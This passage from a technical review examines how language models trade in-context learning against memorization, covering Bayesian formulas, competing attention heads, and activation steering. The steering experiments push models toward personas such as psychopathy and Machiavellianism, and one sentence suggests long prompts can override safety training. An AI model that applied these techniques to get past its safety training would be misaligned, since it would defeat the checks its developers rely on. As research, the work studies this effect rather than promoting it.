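The weight w is the posterior probability of M after training, which is the sigmoid of these log-odds:

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the number of training steps, ΔL is the training loss of G minus that of M, and ΔK measures how much more complex M is. The first term is the evidence from training. It favours M, which fits the training tasks better, but it grows more slowly than t because the network learns less from each further step. The second term is the prior. It favours G because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and M is more complex because it has to store every task.

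Nobody can calculate the complexity of a predictor exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with several standard programs and took the smallest compressed size, K, as their estimate. They set ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) and fitted the constants α, β and γ to a network's outputs.

With just these three constants, fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs, the formula predicted the network's outputs at other stages of training and other levels of diversity. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task dimension. The average R² (the share of variation the formula accounts for) was 0.97 for linear regression. For balls and urns, the average rank correlation was also 0.97, and for classification the formula agreed with the network 92% of the time. The formula worked less well when they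 removed parts of it. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more, in line with Park and colleagues' result.

Early in training η is negative and the network behaves like G. The change to M comes when η reaches zero, at

t* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Because α lies between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the time to memorization. Adding tasks also reduces ΔL, since a predictor that has memorized many urns makes almost the same predictions as one that allows for every possible urn. For both reasons, the time to memorization should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in the balls-and-urns experiments, although the last two measured transitions strayed from the predicted curve. If ΔL became small enough, the network would keep generalizing no matter how long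 it trained.

### Why competition and Bayes' rule are compatible

In this formula, the competition between M and G is just Bayesian inference over two hypotheses. Park and colleagues similarly regard retrieval and inference as Bayesian procedures with different priors. Some researchers had called the generalizing predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be optimal for a learner that starts with a preference for simple solutions, and that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

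That reply makes the Bayesian label rather uninformative, because a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Their account is informative because it uses three constants to predict behaviour across so many training conditions.

The account is also mainly about training, since the weight w depends on the number of training steps and the number of tasks but not on the prompt's contents. Suppose a network has trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 60%, and the prompt comes from a new urn with 30% red balls. After ten draws with three reds, M gives a probability of red of about 60% and G gives 33%. If w is 0.9, the network's prediction is 57%, and no number of further draws can lower it noticeably.

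A fully Bayesian mixture would also use the prompt to revise w. Those ten draws are about four times as probable under G as under M, so the odds on M would fall from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and a longer prompt would make G dominate. With a fixed w, the memorized tasks would keep their share of the answer even if a long prompt contradicted the training. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on tasks from the training set, where it matters less whether w is fixed or revised, and they name unfamiliar tasks as a next step.

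### Recognizing a task and learning one

Large language models train on text rather than lists of urns, so testing them for this kind of competition requires a different measure. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) separated task recognition, which resembles retrieval in Lin and Lee's theory, from task learning, the ability to pick up the rule from the examples. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, which still reveal the kind of task but not which label belongs to which input. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model couldn't rely on the labels' meaning.

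Wang and colleagues applied both tests to versions of the models saved at 16 points in pre-training, with 16 examples in each prompt. The models ranged from Pythia-410M, with 410 million weights, to K2-65B, with 65 billion. They counted a change between neighbouring versions as competition if accuracy rose on one test and fell on the other, both by more than one percentage point. They measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the fall by the rise, so a four-point loss in recognition alongside a two-point gain in learning would score 2.

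Every model showed some competition, a few of them in more than half of the intervals. This is weak evidence that one ability grows at the expense of the other, because two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Models with more intense competition did worse at in-context learning by the end of training, with a correlation of −0.714. But within the Pythia family the larger models mostly had less competition, and larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, so size could explain much of the correlation.

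The measure is also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.591 and found that in-context learning tended to improve during periods of competition, doing so 78% of the time for one model. In the published version, in-context learning tends to stall or decline during those periods.

Their most useful result doesn't depend on this measure. The version of a model best at recognition was usually not the version best at learning, and combining the two versions' outputs gave better results than a single model with more than twice as many weights. The two abilities therefore usually peak at different times, but this could happen even if they never interfered with each other.

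### Answers from the prompt and answers from the weights

Another line of work contrasts in-context learning with in-weights learning, in which the model stores the answer to a particular input during training. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe the choice between them with a gate:

f(x) = a(x) g(x) + (1 − a(x)) h(x)

Here g is the stored answer, h is an answer copied from similar examples in the prompt, and the gate a(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that can vary with the input. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues' weight, the gate allows the same network to answer a familiar question from memory and an unfamiliar one from the prompt.

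The stored answer's excess error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times its input occurs in training. The copied answer is useful from the start, but any irrelevant examples in the prompt keep its error from falling below some minimum. Suppose that this minimum is 0.05 and that the stored answer's error is 1 divided by the number of occurrences. The stored answer then becomes the more accurate of the two after 20 occurrences. An input that appears once in every 1,000 training sequences reaches that number after 20,000 sequences, and one that appears once in every 100,000 reaches it after two million. In-context learning therefore lasts longest for rare inputs and fades as their occurrences accumulate. Chan and colleagues found the same tendency in a real language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, which became worse at using the prompt when they fine-tuned it to memorize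 certain facts.

The gate explains why memory eventually takes over, but not why in-context learning appears at all in tasks where memory would be enough. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason inside a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label, which always matched one of the first two. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it.

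The most telling test swaps the two labels in the prompt. A network that uses the prompt follows the swap, while one that uses its memory gives the old label. The network followed the swap early in training, gradually stopped between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and always gave the old label by the end. The strategy that replaced in-context learning used both memory and the prompt. The network had memorized which label belonged to which character and used this knowledge to choose between the labels in the prompt, so the strategy worked only if the correct label appeared there.

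Singh and colleagues then swapped parts between versions of the network from different stages of training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into any version from early in training onwards hardly changed that version's behaviour. In both strategies, the second layer finds a label and copies it to the output. The strategies share this layer but compete for the first, which links each label to the character before it for in-context learning and processes each label on its own for the later strategy.

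The sharing also helps in-context learning to get started. A network learned very slowly when trained on labels reshuffled for every sequence, a task that only in-context learning can handle. It learned quickly when its second layer came from the memorizing network. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. Their mathematical model of it implied that in-context learning would last if it reached as low a loss as the competing strategy. In-context learning did persist when they made the third character an identical image of one of the first two, which makes matching easier. It also persisted under this change in a 12-layer transformer.

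When labels are swapped, the model can still rely on familiar words and characters. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) uses a stricter test that replaces a word's internal representation with a random vector. The model then has no stored knowledge of that word, so if it can still do the task, it must be relying on the structure of the prompt.

### Recalled facts and stated facts

Researchers often use prompts that contradict a fact to look for competition inside pre-trained language models. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". This conflict is simpler than the one in the minus-sign prompt, since a single statement supplies the answer and the model doesn't have to work out a rule.

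GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, favoured the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Ortu and colleagues traced the scores of the two answers through the network and found that attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, mattered more than the feed-forward layers. Several heads raised the score of the false answer relative to the true one, such as "Google" relative to "Apple". Two other heads, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the true answer.

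These two heads respond to the word "Google" in the prompt by lowering its score; they do not recall Apple. Disabling both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to about 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share from 30% to about 50%.

They also found that the factual answer won more often when the two answers had similar meanings. One might have expected the opposite, since a false answer close to the true one might seem easier to accept.

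Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*", reproduced the main findings on both models but had much less success with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the second sentence of the prompt as a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Together with the original results, theirs give the following shares of factual answers among all prompts:

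| Model and prompt | Before intervention | After intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated sentence (Ortu and colleagues) | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B, repeated sentence (Ortu and colleagues) | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence (Dotsinski and colleagues) | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small, question (Dotsinski and colleagues) | 50% | 64% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question reduced GPT-2's copying as much as boosting the two heads did. The repeated sentence in the original prompt makes copying more likely, so much of the apparent competition between memory and context came from the prompt's wording. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in Llama 3.1 8B or the method for finding the important heads fails on that model.

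They also found two problems with the original prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew, but when the false statement was removed, GPT-2 answered only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly. Many of the prompts also contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could produce the true answer by copying the first word of the product's name. Boosting the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject areas, and product names that contain the answer are common in two of them, cars and computers.

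### What the heads do

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the "factual" heads suppress only falsehoods or all copying by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one. With a true statement, boosting the heads should make the model less likely to give the correct answer only if they suppress all copying. Boosting them tenfold brought the share of correct answers below 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that they suppress copying in general.

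Boosting the same heads helped much less with facts that GPT-2 couldn't copy from the prompt. With a tenfold boost, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject's name contained that answer, but only 23% of the time when it didn't. In 45% of the latter cases, it gave neither answer. If an independent process could supply the fact, suppressing the copy should have revealed it more often, although some of these failures probably involve facts that GPT-2 never learned.

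Some heads favour different answers depending on the type of question. One head in Pythia-6.9B favours the prompt's answer when the question is about a location and the recalled answer when it is about a language. Its average effect is close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it.

This makes it hard to divide a model's heads into two groups. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed dividing them into "memory heads" and "context heads" that might be mutually exclusive. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the two functions are superposed in the same components. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with finding that heads can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Intervening on one head may therefore not reliably steer a model towards either memory or context.

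### Opposition and addition

Even a clean division into opposing heads would not have settled whether the model is Bayesian. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. Apart from a rescaling at the end, this difference is a sum of contributions from each head and feed-forward layer. A head that lowers the score of "Google" by one unit has the same effect on the log-odds as evidence against "Google" with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. In log-odds form, Bayes' rule also adds positive and negative terms, so finding both kinds in a network is compatible with either account.

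Many components add to the same score instead of competing. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall this way, with separate heads for the subject, the relation and both together. In "The capital of France is", one head might raise the scores of many words connected with France, while another raises the scores of many capitals. "Paris" scores highest because both heads raise its score.

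GPT-2's copying heads raise the score that its copy-suppressing heads lower, but the two groups aren't two complete ways of answering the question. The suppressing heads can only act on a word in the prompt, and when they suppress it, another part of the model has to supply the answer. Singh and colleagues' network comes closer to competition between strategies, because each strategy can produce an answer and both depend on the first layer. However, that competition happens over millions of training sequences, not within a single prompt.

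The strongest case against simple addition of evidence would be a prompt that changes the answer without providing any evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a possible example from Cheng and colleagues (2024), who placed a passage before questions that six language models could answer correctly. The models no longer gave their trained answer in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. A text about medieval poetry contains no evidence about who directed *The Dark Knight*, so it should not change the odds between two directors.

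The mechanism that *Three Regimes* proposes doesn't explain this. It combines heads that fail to retain the context with feed-forward layers that overwrite the context with stored knowledge, and both would make the trained answer more likely. A Bayesian could reply that the passage changes what kind of document the model is continuing, which makes a direct answer less likely to come next. Researchers could test this reply by checking whether irrelevant passages lower the scores of all direct answers equally or change the odds between them.

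## Predicting the switch from accumulated evidence

Researchers can estimate a language model's prior from its answers. Bigelow and colleagues proposed a way to do this in November 2025 and presented a revised version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their belief dynamics model compares a target concept, such as a particular personality, with its complement, which covers every other way of answering. The log-odds for the target concept are

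log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of activation steering, a direct intervention on the network's internal state. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to a model's answers. The sigmoid turns the log-odds into the probability of the answer that fits the target concept. (An intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign, so that examples would make the concept less likely, but the final formula has the sign shown here.)

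### Evidence that grows more slowly than the prompt

Bigelow and colleagues begin with a simple likelihood rule, in which each example whose label conflicts with a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the labels in their persona prompts fit the target concept, so each example lowers only the complement's log-likelihood. The evidence for the target would then grow in proportion to N, as in the basic odds formula.

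Real models learn from a prompt more slowly than that. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), for instance, reports that models' prediction loss on time series fell roughly as a power of the length of the context. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the loss on the nth example exceeds its eventual minimum by A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. They take the sum of these amounts as the evidence from N examples:

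A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

The constant γ equals A/(1 − α). If α is 0, every example adds the same amount of evidence. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the total evidence is the square root of N. The first example then adds 1 unit of log-odds, the second adds 0.41 and the sixteenth adds 0.13. Wurgaft and colleagues earlier used the same argument to discount training steps.

The discount on later examples is the least Bayesian part of the model. Under Bayes' rule, an independent example doesn't lose value because others came before it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who reused the formula for their walks over word maps, attribute the diminishing returns to correlations between observations, which would be a Bayesian reason for a discount. But the power law comes from observing how models learn, so its exponent describes the slowdown without explaining it. The derivation is also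 loose, because the loss remaining at the nth example isn't obviously the same as the evidence that example supplies.

Evidence could instead lose weight with age. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models lists of coin flips and recorded the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. In one test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through 100 flips. A Bayesian estimate that weights all flips equally would end near 50%. Multiplying the weight of everything earlier by a fixed factor at each new flip matched the models' behaviour better. The best factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. It was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a flip lost half its weight after five or six more flips. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, so a flip lost more than half its weight at the next flip.

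With the power-law discount, evidence keeps growing as the prompt gets longer, so enough consistent examples will outweigh any finite prior. With forgetting, if each new example adds one unit, the total levels off at about 8.4 units for a factor of 0.88 and about 1.9 for a factor of 0.47. In Gupta and colleagues' version the prior fades as well, so the last few examples determine the answer. Forgetting also makes the order of the examples matter, whereas the power-law term γN^(1−α) depends only on how many there are.

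### Steering as a change of prior

In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a network's internal state while it processes a prompt. Like in-context learning, this leaves the weights unchanged. To find a steering vector d for a personality, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's internal states over questions followed by answers that fit the personality, then subtracted the average over questions followed by answers that don't. They then replaced the state v at one layer with v + m·d. A positive m pushed the model towards the personality, and a negative m pushed it away.

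Their formula for the effect relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal space. The log-odds for the concept then depend on how far the state lies along that direction. If w is the vector that reads off the log-odds, steering changes the reading to

w·(v + m·d) = w·v + m(w·d)

The extra amount, m(w·d), is the same for every prompt. It appears in the formula as the term a·m, where a is the constant w·d. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior because a prior also contributes a fixed amount, whatever the examples are.

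Interpreting steering as a change to the model's prior is partly a convention. A constant has the same effect on the log-odds whether it is added before the network weighs the examples or just before it produces an answer, so a good fit can't show that steering changes anything like a stored prior.

Separate evidence supports the S-shaped response that the formula implies. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that steering produces an S-curve in a simplified network, then tested eleven language models. The share of outputs that showed the target concept mostly followed such a curve, with exceptions that included cases where the steered model produced punctuation instead of relevant words. Steering in either direction also worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text. This would happen if steering replaced a well-trained prior with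 a worse one, but almost any disturbance of a trained network would have the same effect.

### The crossing point

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when b + a·m is negative. If steering has already made it positive, the target concept is more probable even without examples.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N, which reaches zero at 16 examples. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds, they start at −3 and reach zero at 9 examples. If steering subtracts 1, they start at −5 and reach zero at 25.

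| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability if steering adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | +1 | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | +2 | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | +4 | 98% | 99% |

The change in behaviour is gradual in this example, although Bigelow and colleagues describe it as sudden. Without steering, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 3 and 38 examples, and no single example raises it by more than about 3.4 percentage points. With constant evidence of 0.25 per example, the probability would also reach 50% at 16 examples, but it would rise from 10% to 90% between about 7 and 25. Discounting therefore makes the transition start earlier and end later. The "phases" in their diagrams are the regions on either side of the 50% line, and the probability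 can cross that line without a jump.

The exponent 1/(1−α) makes the crossing point sensitive to the constants. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the deficit from 4 to 8 moves the crossing from 16 examples to 64. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 with the other constants fixed moves the crossing from 16 examples to 32. A small error in α can therefore make a prediction about a long prompt badly wrong, even if the curve fits short ones well.

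Steering and examples also trade off at a changing rate. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds has the same effect as one extra example at the start of the prompt, but as nine extra examples once there are 16. If steering worked like a fixed number of extra examples, its effect on the log-odds would shrink as the prompt grew. The formula rules out this shrinkage, a prediction that experiments can test.

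### Personas and flipped labels

The main experiments used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half and "No" to the other half, so a prompt or steering vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not have helped on average.

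Bigelow and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts at each length and steering strength. The fits covered 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each combination of model and persona.

To test the fits, they divided the steering strengths into ten groups of neighbouring values. They fitted the constants to nine groups, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group.

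They also ran a test closer to the minus-sign prompt, because its examples contradict what the model learned in training. The model had to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples systematically rotated the three labels. The formula here compares the rotated labelling with the ordinary one. The model needed many more examples to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona.

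| Model and task | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
| Traits the model already favours | 0.87 | – |

The last row covers traits such as an interest in science or music. For some of them, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula allows. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, adopted the personas after only a few examples. This could reflect a weaker prior against them or stronger evidence from each example, and the crossing point alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

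The choice of tasks favoured the formula. Bigelow and colleagues picked the main personas because the models gave them a low probability at first and adopted them almost fully within 128 examples. The experiments therefore show that the formula describes a switch well when one occurs, but they can't show how often no switch occurs.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula predicts the effect of steering only within a limited range of strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held between −3 and 3 on three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond these ranges, the probability drifted back to 50%, even in prompts with many examples, whereas the formula predicts that stronger steering should make the answer nearly certain.

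Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why the examples stop mattering. A transformer rescales its internal state to a standard size before producing an answer, so a very large added vector makes up almost all of the rescaled state, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a related explanation for the decline in quality. Steering makes the target concept more likely, but the text becomes less coherent once the internal states are outside the region that normal text produces.

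Steering also worked at only one or a few layers in each model, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that some models may not represent the concept along a straight line, or at all, or that their method may have found a poor vector. Any of these might be true, but together they make it hard to say what result would count against the theory. They also couldn't explain why a steering vector calculated from prompts that already contained several examples had a weaker effect than one calculated from single questions, even when scaled to the same length.

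The restriction to two concepts matters most for ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate six emotions after each sentence of a story. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued creatures trapped there. They could predict the ratings from the model's internal states with a linear formula, which supports the idea that models represent concepts as directions. But they found evidence accumulation too variable to model directly, because each new sentence can favour a different emotion by a different amount. For a prompt like this, N is not a useful measure of evidence, and there may be several crossings or none.

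The formula also fits averages better than individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human judgement, where the average of many answers can be close to optimal even if the individual answers aren't. But an average can hide differences between prompts, as in Lin and Lee's GPT-4 results. If each prompt produced an abrupt jump from 0% to 100% at a different number of examples, the average could still match the smooth rise in the table above.

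### Bayesian scaling laws

Before the belief dynamics model, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had fitted a similar formula without steering. It gives the probability of a correct next example after n examples. With two tasks, it amounts to

p = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻

where P⁺ is the probability that the right task assigns to each example, P⁻ is the probability that the rival task assigns to it, and w is the posterior probability of the right task. The log-odds corresponding to w are

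ln(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) + K n ln(P⁺ / P⁻)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the tasks, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. With prior odds of 99 to 1 against the right task, P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, the two tasks become equally probable after about 21 examples.

In this formula, evidence grows linearly and the observed probability levels off at P⁺, which can be well below 100%. In the belief dynamics model, the probability always approaches 100%, but ever more slowly. A learning curve that flattens near 85% could therefore mean that evidence is accumulating more slowly or that the task has a ceiling of 85%. With longer prompts, the probability would keep rising in the first case and stay near 85% in the second.

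Arora and colleagues compared their formula with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, none of which has a Bayesian justification. They fitted all four to small GPT-2-style networks trained on GINC, the artificial dataset from Xie and colleagues, and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The errors below are percentages of the average probability.

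| Formula | GINC, all data fitted | GINC, predicted from the first 5% of examples | Real models, all data fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The four formulas did about equally well when fitted to all the data, and most of the differences on real models were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting long prompts from short ones, but only on GINC, a dataset that was actually generated by a mixture of hidden concepts.

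GINC also allowed them to check the fitted constants against the truth. The fitted priors of the five concepts were roughly equal, as they were in the training data, and K was larger when the examples were longer, in line with Xie and colleagues' theory. Fine-tuning on a single concept eventually shifted the fitted prior abruptly towards it, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-tuning lowered the fitted prior of behaviours it was meant to discourage, but the posterior still rose as examples accumulated. This may be why long prompts sometimes override safety training.

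### How much four constants prove

The belief dynamics model has only four constants for 725 averages, so it can't have achieved its correlations by fitting noise. Arora and colleagues' results show how a formula with more constants can do so. A version of their formula with a separate likelihood for every pair of tasks fitted the GINC data slightly better than the simpler version, but its error in predicting long prompts from short ones was 18.2%, compared with 4.9% for the simpler version.

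But the cross-validation was not a demanding test. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the fit nearly always had data from slightly weaker and stronger steering at all 25 lengths. If behaviour changes smoothly with steering, almost any flexible smooth curve could interpolate between them. Predicting the switch in a long prompt from short prompts alone, as Arora and colleagues did on GINC, would be much harder, especially since N* is so sensitive to α.

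Predictions can also correlate highly with the true values and still be wrong. If every predicted crossing point were twice the true one, the correlation would be 1, but the predictions would be useless for deciding how many examples to put in a prompt. The many long prompts in which the probability is already close to 100% further raise the correlation for behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues gave these prompts less weight when they fitted the constants.

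The fits do support additivity, since a single value of a works at every prompt length and a single pair of values for γ and α works at every steering strength. Additivity could have failed, for example if steering had stopped affecting the log-odds after the first few examples. But it isn't specific to Bayesian systems, because a network's answer scores are largely sums.

Researchers must also estimate the four constants separately for each model and task, so the formula can predict how steering will move a crossing point but not where the crossing point will be for a new task.

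Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap by tying the prior to the complexity of the hypothesis. For their two word maps, they set

b = b₀ − λC

where C is the number of bits needed to list the map's links. It is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. They fitted b₀ and λ to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B and found that λ was positive, which they interpret as a penalty on complicated maps. But with two maps there are only two priors, and two constants can reproduce any pair in which the grid has the lower one. A positive λ therefore means only that the grid started further behind. To show that complexity sets the prior, they would have to use the same b₀ and λ to predict the prior for a third map.

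## A threshold set by density and distance

In their threshold theory, Chang and colleagues try to use the model's internal vectors, instead of constants fitted to its behaviour, to predict a switch. The theory gives every prompt a score called its anchoring strength.

Chang and colleagues released the theory in June 2025 as the Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory (UCCT) and have changed it several times since. Most of the measurements come from the August 2025 version. In November, *The Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory for Language Models* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) renamed it the Unified Contextual Control Theory, which keeps the abbreviation and is a better name because the experiments have nothing to do with consciousness. *The Missing Layer of AGI* (Chang, 2025) changed how the score is measured. The ICML 2026 version of that paper, a position paper retitled *AGI Requires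 a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, also changed the rule for switching.

### Density, distance and the number of examples

According to UCCT, training fills a model with patterns that serve no particular goal, and a prompt acts as an anchor that selects one of them. The anchor can be a set of examples, a retrieved document or an instruction. The basic equation is the same average over hidden possibilities that Xie and colleagues used, with a latent pattern in place of a latent concept. The new element is the anchoring strength:

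S = ρ_d − d_r − log k

Here ρ_d is the density of the target pattern, d_r is the representational distance between that pattern and the model's default, and k is the number of examples. Chang illustrates the first two with a four-year-old who learns the word "cat" from three or four photographs. The child has already seen many furry, four-legged animals, so the photographs fall in a dense region close to what the child knows. Pangolins have scales and an unusual posture, so they lie further away and should take more photographs to learn.

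The August 2025 version gives a method for measuring the score. The researcher first asks the model the question without any examples and converts its answer into a vector, then converts each example and the pattern that the examples share into vectors too. The density is 1 divided by the average distance between pairs of examples, so examples that lie close together give a high density. The representational distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vector for the model's answer without examples and the vector for the shared pattern, so it lies between 0 and 2.

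The probability that the examples succeed is the sigmoid of S. Suppose the examples are 0.5 apart on average, which gives a density of 2, and the distance from the default is 0.6. If these invented values stay fixed as the prompt grows, the formula gives the following results. The last column shows the results if log k has a plus sign instead.

| Examples | S | Probability of success | Probability with + log k |
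|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.71 | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | +0.01 | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | −0.68 | 34% | 97% |
| 16 | −1.37 | 20% | 98% |

With the minus sign, each extra example makes success less likely unless the density rises enough to compensate. Chang and colleagues describe log k as a penalty on complicated prompts, and elsewhere as a way to capture the diminishing returns of extra examples. But diminishing returns mean that each example still helps, only less than the one before, which requires a plus sign. They used + log k when they fitted the formula to data, but returned to − log k in the conclusion of the same version. The abstract of the November version still has the minus sign.

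The formula also fails when the prompt has no examples, because log k is then minus infinity. Success would be certain with the minus sign and impossible with the plus sign. When Chang and colleagues apply the theory to prompts that contain only an instruction, such as one asking the model to argue for or against nuclear power, they leave out the log k term.

The balance between the density term and the others depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If every internal vector were ten times as long, the density would be ten times smaller, while the cosine and log k would stay the same. Repetition also inflates the density. Eight copies of one example have no distance between them, so their density is infinite, although seven of the copies add almost no evidence about the rule.

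### The critical value and three predictions

Chang and colleagues call the critical score S_c. In the main text of the August version, S_c is d_r / ρ_d for prompts with examples. Retrieved documents and fine-tuning lower S_c by adding to the density. For the invented values above, S_c is 0.3, so the prompt with two examples passes the threshold and the prompt with four doesn't. Taken literally, the theory sets a maximum number of examples instead of a minimum.

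The appendix defines the critical value differently:

S_c = (1 / 2τ) ln[(M − 1) / δ]

where M is the number of competing patterns, τ controls how sharp the transition is, and δ sets the desired level of confidence. This value doesn't depend on density or distance at all. The sigmoid implies yet another location for the switch, because it reaches one half at S = 0. In *The Missing Layer*, Chang resolves the conflict by writing the probability as the sigmoid of α(S − θ), where θ is a threshold specific to the task and α controls the sharpness. The price is that researchers have to fit θ to behaviour, as Bigelow and colleagues do with their constants.

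The theory makes three predictions about the transition. The first is that it should begin suddenly, so that a small change to the prompt can change behaviour qualitatively. This is a weak test of the theory because steady accumulation of evidence can produce the same effect.

The threshold for switching a behaviour on should also differ from the threshold for switching it off, which is known as hysteresis. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so in-context hysteresis could only be an effect of the order of examples within a prompt. For example, a model might need four altered sums to adopt a new rule but eight ordinary sums afterwards to abandon it.

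The third prediction, universality, is that transition curves have the same shape across tasks and families of models.

### Addition in three number bases

To test the theory quantitatively, Chang and colleagues needed tasks that were equally difficult but differed in familiarity, so they chose two-digit addition in bases 10, 8 and 9. Decimal arithmetic is common in web text, base 8 has some uses in programming, such as Unix file permissions, and base 9 hardly appears outside recreational mathematics. They gave Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, prompts containing k solved problems and measured its accuracy on 250 new ones. A tag in each problem identified the base.

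| | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 50% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 2.91 |
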